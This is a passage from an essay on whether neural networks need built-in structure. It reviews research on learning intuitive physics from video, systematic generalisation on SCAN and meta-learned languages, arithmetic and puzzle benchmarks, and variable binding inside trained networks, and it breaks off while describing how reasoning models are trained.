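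Those proposals have had much less influence on large systems. *Transformers with Competitive Ensembles of Independent Mechanisms* (2021) added competing modules to the transformer. There is no public evidence that leading models use this design, the shared workspace or the causal adaptation test, though companies disclose too little about their best models to rule it out. Many large models use a mixture of experts, a design that activates only some of a model's components for each piece of text. This resembles Bengio's modules, but it comes from a separate line of work and is used mainly to save computing time.

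The consciousness prior is harder to assess, because a network might learn that a few variables are often enough without a designer building this in. Language models also train on sentences, in which people have already picked out a few concepts at a time, so much of the structure Bengio wanted could come from the data.

Leading models have since improved greatly at tasks Bengio would have assigned to System 2, largely because companies trained them to write out their reasoning step by step. He was right that deep learning could move in this direction. But the models keep their intermediate results in the text they write, and they needed few of the new components that he and his colleagues had designed.

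## Whether knowledge of objects and physics can be learned from observation

Bengio and LeCun wanted networks to learn the idea of an object on their own, while Marcus thought designers might have to build it in. As well as recognising a ball in a picture, someone with this idea expects a ball that rolls behind a box to still be there, and would be surprised if it turned up on the other side of the room.

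Marcus repeats Spelke's argument that it is difficult to see how a child could acquire the abstract idea that hidden objects still exist by association, which means by noticing which experiences go together. A child cannot see or touch a ball behind a box, so the child has no experience of it to associate with anything. LeCun answered that a network could learn such ideas because they would improve its predictions.

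Researchers can test whether a network trained on ordinary video, without any built-in notion of objects, learns to predict that hidden objects still exist. If one did, LeCun would be right that prediction is enough. If networks failed despite enormous amounts of video, or succeeded only when designers divided the scene into objects for them, Marcus's position would look stronger. Neither result would show how infants acquire the idea that hidden objects persist.

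### How to measure surprise

Infants cannot say what they expect, so psychologists measure how long they look. In a well-known 1985 experiment, Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until the infants lost interest. The experimenters then placed a box in the screen's path. In one event, the screen rose, hid the box and stopped when it reached the box. In the other, the screen kept going through the space where the box should have been. The infants looked longer at the impossible event.

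This is the violation-of-expectation method. Its weakness is that infants might look longer for a simpler reason, such as preferring one kind of movement. The experimenters guarded against this by showing the full swing first, so the impossible event involved the more familiar movement.

For a machine, researchers use prediction error in place of looking time. A program takes the start of a video and predicts what comes next as a list of numbers, p₁ to pₙ. Another list, z₁ to zₙ, describes the frames that actually follow. The error is

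E = (|p₁ − z₁| + … + |pₙ − zₙ|) / n

The researchers run the program on two videos that are identical except for one impossible event. They count the answer as correct if the program's prediction error is larger for the impossible video, so guessing would score 50 per cent. They call this error "surprise", but a prediction can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to physics.

### PLATO, which started with objects

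In 2022 Luis Piloto and three colleagues at DeepMind applied this method to PLATO, a network designed with infants in mind. They gave it masks showing which pixels belonged to each object and information for tracking the objects between frames. PLATO learned to represent each object as a list of numbers and to predict how these lists would change. In tests of five concepts, including solidity and continuity of movement, its prediction errors were then larger for impossible events than for possible ones, and 28 hours of video were enough training for this. Similar networks that were not given the division into objects did much worse.

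This was good evidence for the first item on Marcus's list, representations of objects. PLATO learned how objects behave, but its designers had specified what the objects were. The comparison networks were weaker evidence that specifying the objects is necessary, because they were small by later standards and were trained only on simple artificial scenes.

### What V-JEPA learned from ordinary video

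Meta's V-JEPA, the video version of LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture, receives no masks marking out objects. During training, the program hides a block of the picture throughout a clip, and the network predicts an abstract description of the missing part. Garrido, Ballas, LeCun and five colleagues tested what the network had learned about physics in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025).

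They trained the main version on about two million videos. Most of the footage was tutorials, such as cooking lessons, which came to about 15 years of viewing. They then used three existing tests, with no further training:

- **IntPhys**, which consists of simple artificial scenes, some with objects that vanish or change shape. V-JEPA picked out the impossible video in 98 per cent of pairs.
- **GRASP**, which covers a wider range of concepts, including gravity and collisions. V-JEPA scored 66 per cent.
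- **InfLevel**, a more realistic test that Marcus and Baillargeon had helped to write. V-JEPA scored 62 per cent.

VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did only slightly better than untrained networks, as did Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which answer questions about video in words. Garrido and colleagues concluded that a general learning principle can produce an understanding of intuitive physics, and that this understanding "does not require hardwired *core knowledge*".

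This conclusion looks too broad when the results are separated by concept. A smaller version of V-JEPA, analysed in more detail, detected violations of object permanence, the principle that hidden objects continue to exist, in 86 per cent of IntPhys pairs, against 51 per cent for untrained networks. But on GRASP it was not significantly better than untrained networks at solidity, collisions or constancy of colour. On InfLevel it was better only at object permanence, and not at gravity or solidity. Solidity is one of the clearest examples of what Spelke thinks infants start with. The researchers suggested that collisions and similar events might be too rare in the videos, or too fast for the frame rate.

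For each model and concept, they also chose the number of earlier frames that gave the best score. The results therefore show the best each model could do. This is a reasonable way to look for an ability, but it can overstate how strong the ability is.

Because VideoMAEv2 did so badly, Garrido and colleagues thought the most important choice in V-JEPA's design was to have it predict abstract descriptions. The exact prediction task mattered less. V-JEPA was not trained to predict the future, and a version trained to do so did slightly worse on IntPhys.

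### A harder test

Four months later, several of the same researchers showed how much the result depended on simple scenes. For *IntPhys 2*, Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) made 1,416 videos with realistic lighting, moving cameras and objects that stay out of sight for longer. The videos come in groups of four. In one group, a ball rolls down a path with or without a brick in the way, and either changes course or rolls straight on. Rolling straight on is impossible with the brick there and normal without it, so a model can't succeed just by learning that one kind of movement is impossible.

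| Model | What it predicts | Original IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Abstract descriptions of video | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Abstract descriptions of video | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Cosmos | Compressed video | 85.4% | 49.4% |
| VideoMAEv2 | Pixels | 59.4% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Text | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| People | | | 96.4% |

Most of the models' scores are the best of about a dozen runs with different settings, so the gap is, if anything, larger than it looks. V-JEPA 2 had trained on much more video than V-JEPA, which helped only a little.

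In 2026 a very different method apparently closed most of this gap. *GEOPHYS* (Internò, Pondaven and colleagues, 2026) reported 93.3 per cent on IntPhys 2 with four networks trained only on still images. Each network turns every frame of a video into a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space, so the video becomes a path. The method measures how sharply the path bends or how unevenly it moves, and treats the more irregular video as the impossible one. The networks catch different violations, and the researchers combined their answers.

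Internò and colleagues explicitly do not claim that the networks have learned physics, which would be a remarkable success for learning. They call the link between irregular paths and impossible events purely statistical. A system can apparently score high on IntPhys 2 without predicting where a hidden object is.

### Does the network keep track of a hidden ball?

Xie and Alanwar (2026) looked directly for such a prediction in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*. They hid a moving ball from V-JEPA 2, had its predictor fill in the hidden region, and compared the result with the network's representations of two versions of the scene, one in which the ball was still there and one in which it had vanished.

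Just after the ball disappeared, the version of V-JEPA 2 that did best on IntPhys made predictions closer to the scene with the ball in 92 per cent of cases. About a quarter of a second later, the figure was zero. When the researchers also hid most of the surrounding picture, as in V-JEPA's training, this version kept predicting the ball for about 1.1 seconds, but two other sizes of the network still stopped almost at once. When the ball was stationary, all three kept predicting it in only a minority of cases. Infants in the drawbridge experiment had to remember a stationary box for several seconds.

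After a box closed over the ball, a simple classifier could still tell from the network's description of the visible box whether there was a ball inside, with at least 91 per cent accuracy for 3.5 seconds. But the predictor hardly used this information. Half a second after the box closed, it put a ball there in only 2 per cent of scenes.

Xie and Alanwar then trained the predictor for another 3,000 steps on artificial scenes in which balls went into boxes. It now predicted the ball inside the box every time, and its score on the original IntPhys rose from 84 to 93 per cent. In control experiments, however, training on scenes without containers or scenes without any movement raised the score just as much. The IntPhys score is evidently a poor measure of whether a network keeps track of hidden objects.

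A smaller preprint, *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026), points to the same conclusion. It describes simulations of a ball that falls towards either a solid platform or an opening, and then either stops at the height of the platform or keeps falling. Stopping is impossible only over the opening, but V-JEPA 2's prediction error was higher on average for stopping in both cases. The error therefore depended on how the ball moved, not on whether the movement was physically possible.

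These findings weaken the claim that V-JEPA has made core knowledge unnecessary, but they don't show that LeCun was wrong about prediction. When Xie and Alanwar continued V-JEPA 2's usual kind of training on natural video alone, the network kept track of a hidden moving ball for 1.1 to 1.6 seconds, though it still tended to lose track of a stationary one. A network can clearly learn something about hidden objects through prediction, but what it learns depends a great deal on which videos the designers use and which parts they hide.

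### Learning from what a child sees

A network that needs 15 years of instructional video is not a good model of an infant. Garrido and colleagues also trained V-JEPA on only 128 hours of video, and it still scored above 70 per cent on every concept they considered in IntPhys. But they kept the total amount of training the same, equivalent to 30 years of video, so the network went through the 128 hours about 2,000 times.

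Tutorials are also unlike what infants see, since adults choose what to film and keep it in view. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, trained V-JEPA on SAYCam, 472 hours of video from head cameras that three young children wore for about two hours a week. The network scored 50 per cent on IntPhys 2, which is chance. But V-JEPA 2, trained on more than 3,000 times as much video, reached only 52 per cent in the same comparison. When every network does so badly, the test can't show whether a child's view is better or worse to learn from. Su and colleagues suspected that children learn partly by moving and handling things, which a recording cannot capture. SAYCam also records only a small part of what the three children saw.

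Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, used a larger collection of videos, about 868 hours from children's head cameras, and the test DeepMind had made for PLATO. They compared the usual measure, error over the whole picture, with error at the exact place and time of the violation. Early in training, the two measures gave different answers for 43 of 150 pairs, and each was right less than half the time. The measures mostly agreed by the end of training, but accuracy had improved only modestly.

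The same comparison casts doubt on one apparent success of the SAYCam network. On continuity of movement, the network was right in about 80 per cent of pairs by the usual measure, but in only 54 per cent when Xu and Cai counted just the error where the violation happened, because much of the difference in "surprise" came from elsewhere in the picture.

Networks have done better at learning words from a child's experience. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and three colleagues at NYU reported training a network on 61 hours of head-camera video from one child in the SAYCam collection, recorded when the child was between 6 and 25 months old. The network learned by matching frames with the speech that accompanied them. Given a word such as "ball" and four pictures, it chose the right picture about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. This was an advance on the AI systems that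 Marcus had criticised in 2018 for needing far more data than children to learn new words.

Vong and colleagues showed that a fairly general network can learn to connect some words to things without built-in assumptions about what words mean. But the test used common nouns and visible objects, and it did not require the network to predict anything about an object once it was out of sight.

The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, applies a similar limit to text. In its main tracks, researchers train language models on at most 10 million or 100 million words. The higher figure is roughly what a child might hear by early adolescence. In the first year, the best entries outperformed some models trained on trillions of words. The organisers found that a better network design helped much more than presenting easy material first. In the second year, no entry that learned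 from both pictures and text beat the organisers' baseline models.

The results on grammar count against the strongest claims that children could not learn it from what they hear, but they do not show that children start with as little built-in structure as these models. The entrants also trained their models on the same texts many times, and they chose their designs after years of experiments with much larger models.

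### What a network can learn and what an animal does learn

If a future version of V-JEPA passed every test of object permanence after training only on video, that would show that the information is in the video and that a general learner can extract it. Infants might still be born with the concept of object permanence, even though they could have learned it.

Newborn chicks are useful for studying what can be learned from observation because researchers can control everything they see from the moment they hatch. A chick that has seen one object from a limited range of angles can recognise it from new ones. Lalit Pandey, Samantha Wood and Justin Wood simulated the chambers in which they raise chicks and trained vision transformers on the views a chick would have there. In 2023 they reported that the transformers learned to do this too. The networks had no built-in knowledge of objects and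 learned by giving similar descriptions to views that came close together in time. A general learner with as much experience as a chick seems to be enough for this ability.

An experiment on object permanence gave a different result. In 2024 Justin Wood, Spelke and three colleagues reported raising chicks in a virtual world where any object that went out of sight reappeared somewhere else. The chicks saw thousands of these events and no normal ones, but when tested they still searched as if hidden objects stayed where they were. Chicks that had never seen one object hide another did the same.

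A learner that relied on prediction should have picked up the rule of the strange world, since it was perfectly regular. The chicks' failure to do so is therefore much stronger evidence for innate knowledge than any network's failure on IntPhys 2. But chicks have to follow their mother within hours of hatching, and human infants could be different. No one can ethically raise a child in such a world to find out.

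The two kinds of evidence are compatible. Marcus mentions that newborn babies make stepping movements when partly submerged in water, and that experience later adjusts this built-in pattern. An animal may similarly start with a rough expectation that objects persist, then learn the details from what it sees.

How children come to understand objects matters less to someone building a machine. A company can train a network on more video than anyone could watch in a lifetime, then copy the trained network without repeating the training. If the network learns to keep track of hidden objects reliably, it makes no practical difference that a chick develops the same ability before hatching. The chick is still evidence that a small brain can have this ability with almost no training, which should interest anyone who wants to spend less on computing.

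### Can a machine learn physics by reading?

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in January 2022, LeCun gave his own example of something that could not be learned from text. If an object such as a book is lying on a table and someone pushes the table, everyone knows that the book will move too. He believed that no text explained this because it was too obvious to write down, so no language model would ever learn it, however large it became.

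He had long thought that language was overrated. According to See, at Stanford in 2018 he gave the example of orangutans, which he considered almost as intelligent as people despite having no language. If he was right about orangutans, an animal can understand the physical world without language, but a machine might still be able to learn about it from language.

LeCun's specific prediction failed quickly. ChatGPT was released before the end of 2022, and people who tried his question on it and its successors got the right answer. His example was well known by then, so later models may have been trained on it, and many were also trained on images. But current models routinely answer similar questions about other objects correctly. LeCun seems to have overlooked how much can be inferred from text that doesn't state it directly. Few people write that objects move with the table they are on,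 but many have written about carrying a tray of drinks or loading a van, and those descriptions imply it.

His claim has more support if he meant that reading does not teach a model to understand what it sees. Gemini 2.5 Flash could certainly have explained in words that a ball cannot pass through a brick, yet it scored 56 per cent on IntPhys 2. Some of its mistakes may have come from poor visual input, since these models receive only a sample of a video's frames. *QuantiPhy* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could estimate numerical quantities in more than 3,300 examples that combine video and text. It found that models often gave plausible answers with the wrong numbers, and relied more on facts memorized in training than on the video and text they were given. Models have improved so quickly that these scores may already be out of date.

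The amount of text also matters. The second BabyLM Challenge included a test of basic knowledge about the world, such as physical relations, and even the best entries did only a little better than chance. These models had learned a good deal of grammar from 100 million words but very little about how things behave. Larger language models do learn such facts, but from far more text than any child could read.

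## Whether networks can extend a rule beyond their training examples

Marcus and Bengio agreed in Montreal that the neural networks of 2019 were bad at applying a rule to cases unlike their training examples. They disagreed about whether to fix this with built-in operations over variables or with better ways of learning.

Much of Marcus's evidence came from very small networks, such as the one that never learned to copy a final 1. Researchers have since tested larger networks for the same weakness, using invented languages, altered arithmetic problems and puzzles. Some have also looked inside trained networks for anything that works like a variable.

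### The SCAN test

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that anyone who understands "John saw Mary" must also understand "Mary saw John". They called this property systematicity. A symbolic system has it by default, because it builds both sentences from the same parts, but a neural network might learn one sentence without the other.

Within weeks of the NYU debate, Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, turned this argument into a test for modern networks. Brenden Lake worked at NYU and Marco Baroni at Facebook's AI research group, so they were colleagues of the two debaters. Their test, SCAN, uses a tiny language of 13 words, which combine into 20,910 commands. Each command has exactly one correct sequence of actions:

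- "jump left" means LTURN JUMP
- "jump around right" means RTURN JUMP, four times over
- "jump opposite left and walk thrice" means LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK

Lake and Baroni tried 180 versions of the recurrent network, which reads a command one word at a time. They trained each version on some of the commands and tested it on the rest. The results depended on which commands they left out of training.

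| Test | Commands in training | Commands in the test | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80% of all commands | The other 20% | 99.8% |
| Length | Those that need up to 22 actions | Those that need 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" | "Turn left" by itself, and all commands without it | Longer commands with "turn left" | 90.3% |
| "Jump" | "Jump" by itself, and all commands without it | Longer commands with "jump" | 1.2% |

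The networks did well on the random test even with much less training data. Trained on only 4 per cent of the commands, one network got about 93 per cent of the others right, so it had not just memorized whole commands. But it could usually assemble a new command from long pieces it had already seen.

The difference between "turn left" and "jump" arises because other commands, such as "walk left", also include a left turn. The networks therefore saw that action in many contexts, whereas JUMP appeared only after the one-word command "jump". That command made up about a tenth of their 100,000 training trials, so lack of practice cannot explain this failure, though it could explain why Marcus's four-digit network failed.

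A better explanation is that the network had learned to treat "jump" as unlike everything else. Its internal representation of "run" was similar to those of "look" and "walk", but its representation of "jump" was not close to any other, so nothing it learned about "run twice" carried over to "jump twice". Someone who understood "twice" as a rule would not have needed to see longer commands with "jump", but the network did. When Lake and Baroni added 8 of them to the training, the best network got 38 per cent of the remaining "jump" commands right, and with 32 it got 88 per cent.

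Even the successes were sometimes inconsistent. One network correctly carried out "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on the shorter command "jump right and turn left".

Marcus cited these results in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, and they fit his argument well. But the "jump" test may be slightly unfair, because nothing in the training commands indicates that jumping is the same sort of action as walking. People know this only because they already speak English. Lake and Baroni raised this point themselves. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalization. In *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), Lake, Baroni and a colleague tested new combinations of words that the networks had already seen in many contexts. The networks generalized considerably better, though still not as they would if they were following a rule.

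Some design changes also helped. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), convolutional networks did better than recurrent ones on SCAN, but their mistakes followed no pattern, so they had not fully mastered any of the rules. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) reported a larger improvement from a network that handles the arrangement of words separately from their meanings. This network had more built-in structure than usual but no programmed rules, so it was much closer to what Bengio wanted than to a classical symbolic system.

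### Practising on 100,000 small languages

Lake and Baroni had suggested another remedy in 2017, training a network on many tasks with similar rules so that it would learn how to learn them. In 2023 they reported a success with this method in *Nature*. Their paper, *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, compared a network with 25 people on the same task.

Participants had to work out a small invented language from 14 examples. In one version, "dax" means a red circle, "wif" a green one and "lug" a blue one. "Dax fep" means three red circles, "wif blicket dax" means green, red, green, and "dax kiki lug" means blue, red. So "fep" repeats a colour three times, "blicket" puts the first colour on both sides of the second, and "kiki" swaps whatever stands on either side of it. They then had to interpret new phrases such as "wif blicket dax kiki lug", which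 means blue, green, red, green.

The network was an ordinary transformer with only about 1.4 million weights. Lake and Baroni trained it on 100,000 such languages, each with its own randomly generated rules. The network received the examples and the question together, and training adjusted its weights to make the right answer more likely. The researchers then fixed the weights and tested the network on the language they had given the people, which they had kept out of the training.

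| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct answers longer than any in the examples | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Share of errors that translate each word as one circle | 24.4% | 56.3% |

These figures come from sampling the network's answers according to the probabilities it gave them. When it always chose its most probable answer, the best of ten training runs got everything right. Lake and Baroni had deliberately mixed typical human mistakes into the training at about the rate people made them, so the similarity between the network's errors and people's is less impressive than it may seem.

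The method also worked on SCAN's "jump" test. After ordinary training, the same kind of transformer got less than 1 per cent of the test right, but it got 99.8 per cent right when the researchers kept exchanging the meanings of words of the same type during training. This gave the network the hint that had been missing in 2017, that "jump" is the same type of word as "walk" and "run". The method failed completely on SCAN's length test.

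Lake and Baroni concluded that they had answered Fodor and Pylyshyn. The main objection is that the training supplied the missing bias. A program with explicit rules generated all 100,000 languages, and in each one a word such as "fep" worked the same way for every colour it could apply to. The network therefore had extensive practice at exactly the skill it needed, while the people had no special practice. Lake and Baroni agree that the bias came from the training, but they see this as the point of the experiment, since it shows that a standard network does not need the bias built in. They also suggest that children may practise something similar as they learn to speak.

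This seems a fair answer to anyone who claims that networks must have symbols built in, but it is less clear that the network learned a general ability. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, found that 179 of the 200 languages used to check the network during training had combinations of rules that also occurred in the training languages, ignoring which words and colours stood for what. When they reran a trained network on these 200 languages, it answered only 41 per cent of the questions correctly in the worst case. It kept confusing a word for "twice" with a word for "thrice".

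Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, tested the most systematic version of the network more thoroughly. They kept the language from the human experiment but generated 100 new questions and tried each with every assignment of colours to words. The network answered 51 questions correctly every time, 24 only some of the time, and 25 never.

One question the network sometimes missed had the form "red surround blue after blue thrice", for which the answer is blue, blue, blue, red, blue, red. Its accuracy on this form was 62 per cent when green was the colour it had seen only by itself in the examples, but 16 per cent when that colour was yellow, although the choice of colour should make no difference to the rule.

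Goodale and Mascarenhas also changed the number of repetitions. In training, every rule had produced between two and eight circles. The network could learn a new word that meant "repeat five times", but not one that meant "repeat nine times" or even "repeat once". New networks trained without any rules of length four could not reliably learn such rules later, even though their training had included lengths three and five.

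This closely resembles what Marcus found with even and odd numbers. The network had learned operations that worked for any colour, but it had not learned repetition in general. Lake and Baroni had warned that their method does not automatically extend to forms of generalization the network has not practised, so these results limit their conclusion more than they refute it. Nobody gave the 100 new questions to the human participants, who might also have found some of them hard.

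Goodale and Mascarenhas have a second objection, which would stand however well a network scored on tests. They point out that Fodor and Pylyshyn never denied that a network could behave systematically, but wanted to know why human minds always do. A network that happens to become systematic after the right training does not explain that. The objection matters for psychology but not for engineering, where systematic behaviour is enough.

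### Altered arithmetic problems

A large language model is far bigger than a network with 1.4 million weights, and it might pick up general rules from the trillions of words it learns from. In December 2019, the month of the Montreal debate, Marcus showed that GPT-2, OpenAI's language model at the time, had not learned even simple arithmetic. In his example, six frogs are on a log, two leave and three join. GPT-2 continued the story by putting the number of frogs at seventeen. He called this kind of intelligence "pointillistic" because it works in many cases but fails unpredictably in others that look much the same.

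Within a few years, language models were solving most of the problems in GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic questions. But the problems were on the internet, so the models might have seen them in training. In October 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and five colleagues at Apple published GSM-Symbolic to find out how much this mattered. They turned 100 of the problems into templates and produced 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers. A model that had learned the method for solving a problem should do equally well on every version.

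Most of the models did a little worse on the new versions, and their scores varied from one set to another. The strongest models lost very little. Desi Ivanova and two colleagues later argued that many of the differences were small enough to be due to chance, and that the new problems tended to have larger numbers, which made the arithmetic harder. This part of the study is therefore weak evidence that the models had memorized the answers.

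The researchers' second change, adding a sentence that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer, had a much larger effect. In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Accuracy on problems like this fell by up to 65 per cent, and by 17.5 percentage points for o1-preview, an early model that OpenAI had trained to reason step by step.

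The researchers concluded that the models were imitating patterns of reasoning from their training data. This is plausible, because numbers in school problems nearly always matter. But a model that answers 185 has added and subtracted correctly. It wrongly assumed that the small kiwis were relevant, so the result is stronger evidence about its judgement than about whether it can extend a rule. The researchers did not give the same problems to people, some of whom would surely have subtracted the five too.

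The kiwi problem has since become famous, which makes it nearly useless for testing newer models.

### The Tower of Hanoi

Much of the same team published *The Illusion of Thinking* in June 2025. Parshin Shojaee and five colleagues at Apple gave four puzzles to models that reason step by step, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Puzzles are useful because researchers can make them longer without changing the rules.

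In the Tower of Hanoi, a player has to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three disks take 7 moves and ten take 1,023. The models did well with a few disks, but with ten their accuracy was close to zero. As the puzzles neared the size at which the models failed, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the correct procedure in the question hardly helped.

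Marcus welcomed the paper as support for what he had argued since the 1990s. The result about the procedure seems to help his case most, because a conventional program that can follow the procedure for three disks can also follow it for ten.

The best-known reply appeared within days. Alex Lawsen, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote it with Claude Opus and later said that he had meant it partly as a joke and that it contained mistakes. It still made two serious points. The first was that the models' output is limited in length. A solution for 15 disks has 32,767 moves. At roughly ten tokens (short pieces of text) per move, it would take over 300,000 tokens, but the models could write only about 64,000. A solution for ten disks needs only about 10,000 tokens, however, so the limit does not explain why the models failed at that size.

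The second point was correct. In another of the puzzles, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat under certain restrictions. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet the Apple researchers had counted the models' answers in those cases as failures.

Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and three colleagues in Spain repeated both tests in July 2025. When they used only river crossings that had a solution, the models could get more than 100 pairs across. But these crossings require a boat that holds at least four, and with such a boat a simple repeated pattern is enough. In the Tower of Hanoi, the researchers let the models give a few moves at a time, so length was no longer a problem. The models still had difficulty at around eight disks.

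There is another possible explanation for the sudden failure. Suppose a model follows the rule correctly but makes a random slip on one move in a thousand. Its chance of completing the puzzle without an error is 0.999 to the power of the number of moves:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

A small, constant error rate can therefore cause a steep fall in accuracy. A person working without paper would show the same pattern, and nobody would conclude that they did not understand the rule. In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues reported a solution for 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. Their program prompted a language model for one move at a time and chose each move by a vote among several answers. The model could evidently apply the rule to a single move very reliably, but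 much of the reliability over a million moves came from the program around it.

Lawsen also reported in his reply that models could write a short program to solve the puzzle for 15 disks. Knowing a procedure and carrying it out are different abilities, and *The Illusion of Thinking* mostly tested the second. Marcus can reasonably answer that symbol manipulation has to include both. The particular numbers are weak evidence for either side, since the models in the study were well behind the best ones a year later.

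### Variables inside trained networks

Test scores can only suggest whether a network uses variables or shortcuts. Researchers can also examine the numbers inside a working network, change some of them and see how its answer changes.

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, did this with a transformer they had trained on short computer programs. Each program had 16 lines such as k = 2, j = k and w = j, which assign a letter either a digit or the value of another letter. The last line was a query for the value of one letter. To find w in this example, the network has to trace w to j, j to k, and k to 2, and ignore irrelevant lines.

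The network learned this in three stages. At first it guessed digits and was right about 12 per cent of the time. It then learned to answer with the digit in the first or second line, which was often correct and brought its accuracy to 56 per cent. Much later it learned to follow the chain of letters, and its accuracy rose above 99.9 per cent.

To find out how the network followed the chain, the researchers ran it on two programs that differed only in the digit at the start of the chain. They copied some internal numbers from one run into the other and checked whether the answer changed to match. This showed where the digit was at each stage, and it usually moved along the chain from one letter to the next. The network also kept digits and letter names in separate parts of its internal code. Exchanging only the digit part produced the expected answer in 92 per cent of cases, and exchanging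 only the name part did so in 87 per cent.

This is good evidence against the view that designers have to build in variable binding. The transformer has attention, which Bengio regarded as a form of binding, but it had to learn from examples what a variable was and how to look one up.

The study is much weaker evidence about generalization, because the same generator produced the training and test programs. Both used the same 26 letters and chains of one to four steps, so the test did not show whether the network could follow a five-step chain or use a new symbol. When the answer was in the first line, the network still tended to use its shortcut and take the digit directly from that line. It had a rule for the cases where the shortcut failed, which is not quite what Marcus means by a rule that applies to everything.

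Large language models seem to have acquired something similar from ordinary text. Wu and colleagues describe work by Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt, who studied how models keep track of which property belongs to which thing. They found that the models attach the same kind of internal tag to a thing and its property, with a different tag for each such pair. Every sufficiently large model in the two families they examined did this, and the tags still worked when the researchers transferred them from one task to another.

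A 2025 experiment by Yukang Yang, Taylor Webb and colleagues is even closer to the original dispute. They gave Llama 3, an open language model from Meta, patterns of arbitrary words in the form ABA or ABB, the same patterns that Marcus had played to infants in 1999, and had it complete a new example. Inside the model, they found one group of components that replaced each word with a code for its role in the pattern. A second group predicted which role came next, and a third retrieved the word that filled it. The researchers described this as a symbolic mechanism that had emerged through training.

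In 2019 Marcus could still argue that nobody had shown that a standard network learns operations over variables. He no longer can, because researchers have since found mechanisms for binding variables in such networks. But he had always allowed that a network might implement symbols, and he could point out that these mechanisms work alongside shortcuts, so a model that has one may not use it whenever it should.

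### What counts as outside the training data

Lake and Baroni could say exactly which SCAN commands their networks had seen. Nobody outside the company that built a leading language model can do this, because the training data is mostly secret and covers a large part of what people have written. When the model solves a problem, critics can suggest that the data contained something similar, and when it fails, defenders can suggest that it needed a better question or more training. Both may be right, but it is often impossible to check.

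Better records would not entirely settle which cases are outside the training data, because that depends on how one describes the data. "Jump twice" is outside the SCAN training set if one compares strings of words, but Lake and Baroni point out that it is another example of a familiar kind if one describes each command as a verb followed by "twice". In a sense, the new case is then inside the training data for a learner that has found the rule. The 2023 network managed this with new colours but not with nine repetitions. It is therefore better to ask which changes a network can handle, since asking whether it can generalize outside its training data is too vague.

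One way to test this is to keep the rule the same and vary only how common the examples are. In 2023 Thomas McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode messages in which every letter had been moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It succeeded 51 per cent of the time when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13 per cent when it was an unlikely string of words, although the same rule decodes both. When the researchers later tested o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, it did much better overall but still had more trouble with unlikely answers. This suggests that training can make a model more rule-like by degrees, and that such a model is neither a pure rule-follower nor a pure memorizer.

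The studies so far suggest several things that a clean test would need:

- The researchers should know what was in the training data, either because they trained the network themselves or because the data is public.
- They should invent the rule after training has finished and assign its words and symbols at random. They should also repeat the test with many assignments, since the network that Goodale and Mascarenhas tested did much worse with yellow than with green.
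- They should change one thing at a time. A longer puzzle tests endurance as well as knowledge of the rule, and an irrelevant sentence tests judgement.
- They should check that every problem has a solution and that the model has room to write it.
- People should take the same test with the same instructions.

Woydt and colleagues would add an examination of the network's internal representations, because a high score can come from shortcuts that happen to work.

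Researchers can do all of this with small networks, but the results may not apply to large ones. With the largest models, they cannot meet the first condition without a company's help. A company could, for example, remove all discussion of a simple mathematical operation from a large model's training data, then explain the operation to the trained model and see how far the model could apply it. This would be expensive, and the company could not easily be sure that the filter had caught every mention.

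## Whether today's reasoning systems are neural networks, symbolic systems or both

Since late 2024, the strongest language models have written out their reasoning before answering, and many can also run computer programs. Marcus regards such systems as the hybrids he had recommended for decades. They could equally be ordinary neural networks that learned to reason, as Bengio had hoped. The right description depends on what the designers programmed and what the network learned.

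### How a reasoning model works

A language model writes one token at a time, and the network does a fixed amount of calculation for each token. This makes problems with several steps harder to answer immediately. Writing out the steps lets the network do more calculation and keep intermediate results. For example, a model that answers 47 × 36 immediately has to find 1,692 in a few passes through its layers. The task is easier if it first writes that 47 × 30 is 1,410 and 47 × 6 is 282, because it can then read these results back and add them.

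In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed that language models solve more problems if the question includes examples worked out step by step. OpenAI went further with o1, which it released in September 2024 after training it to reason by reinforcement learning. OpenAI gave few details, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own method in January 2025, when it released R1:

1. The model writes several solutions to the same problem.
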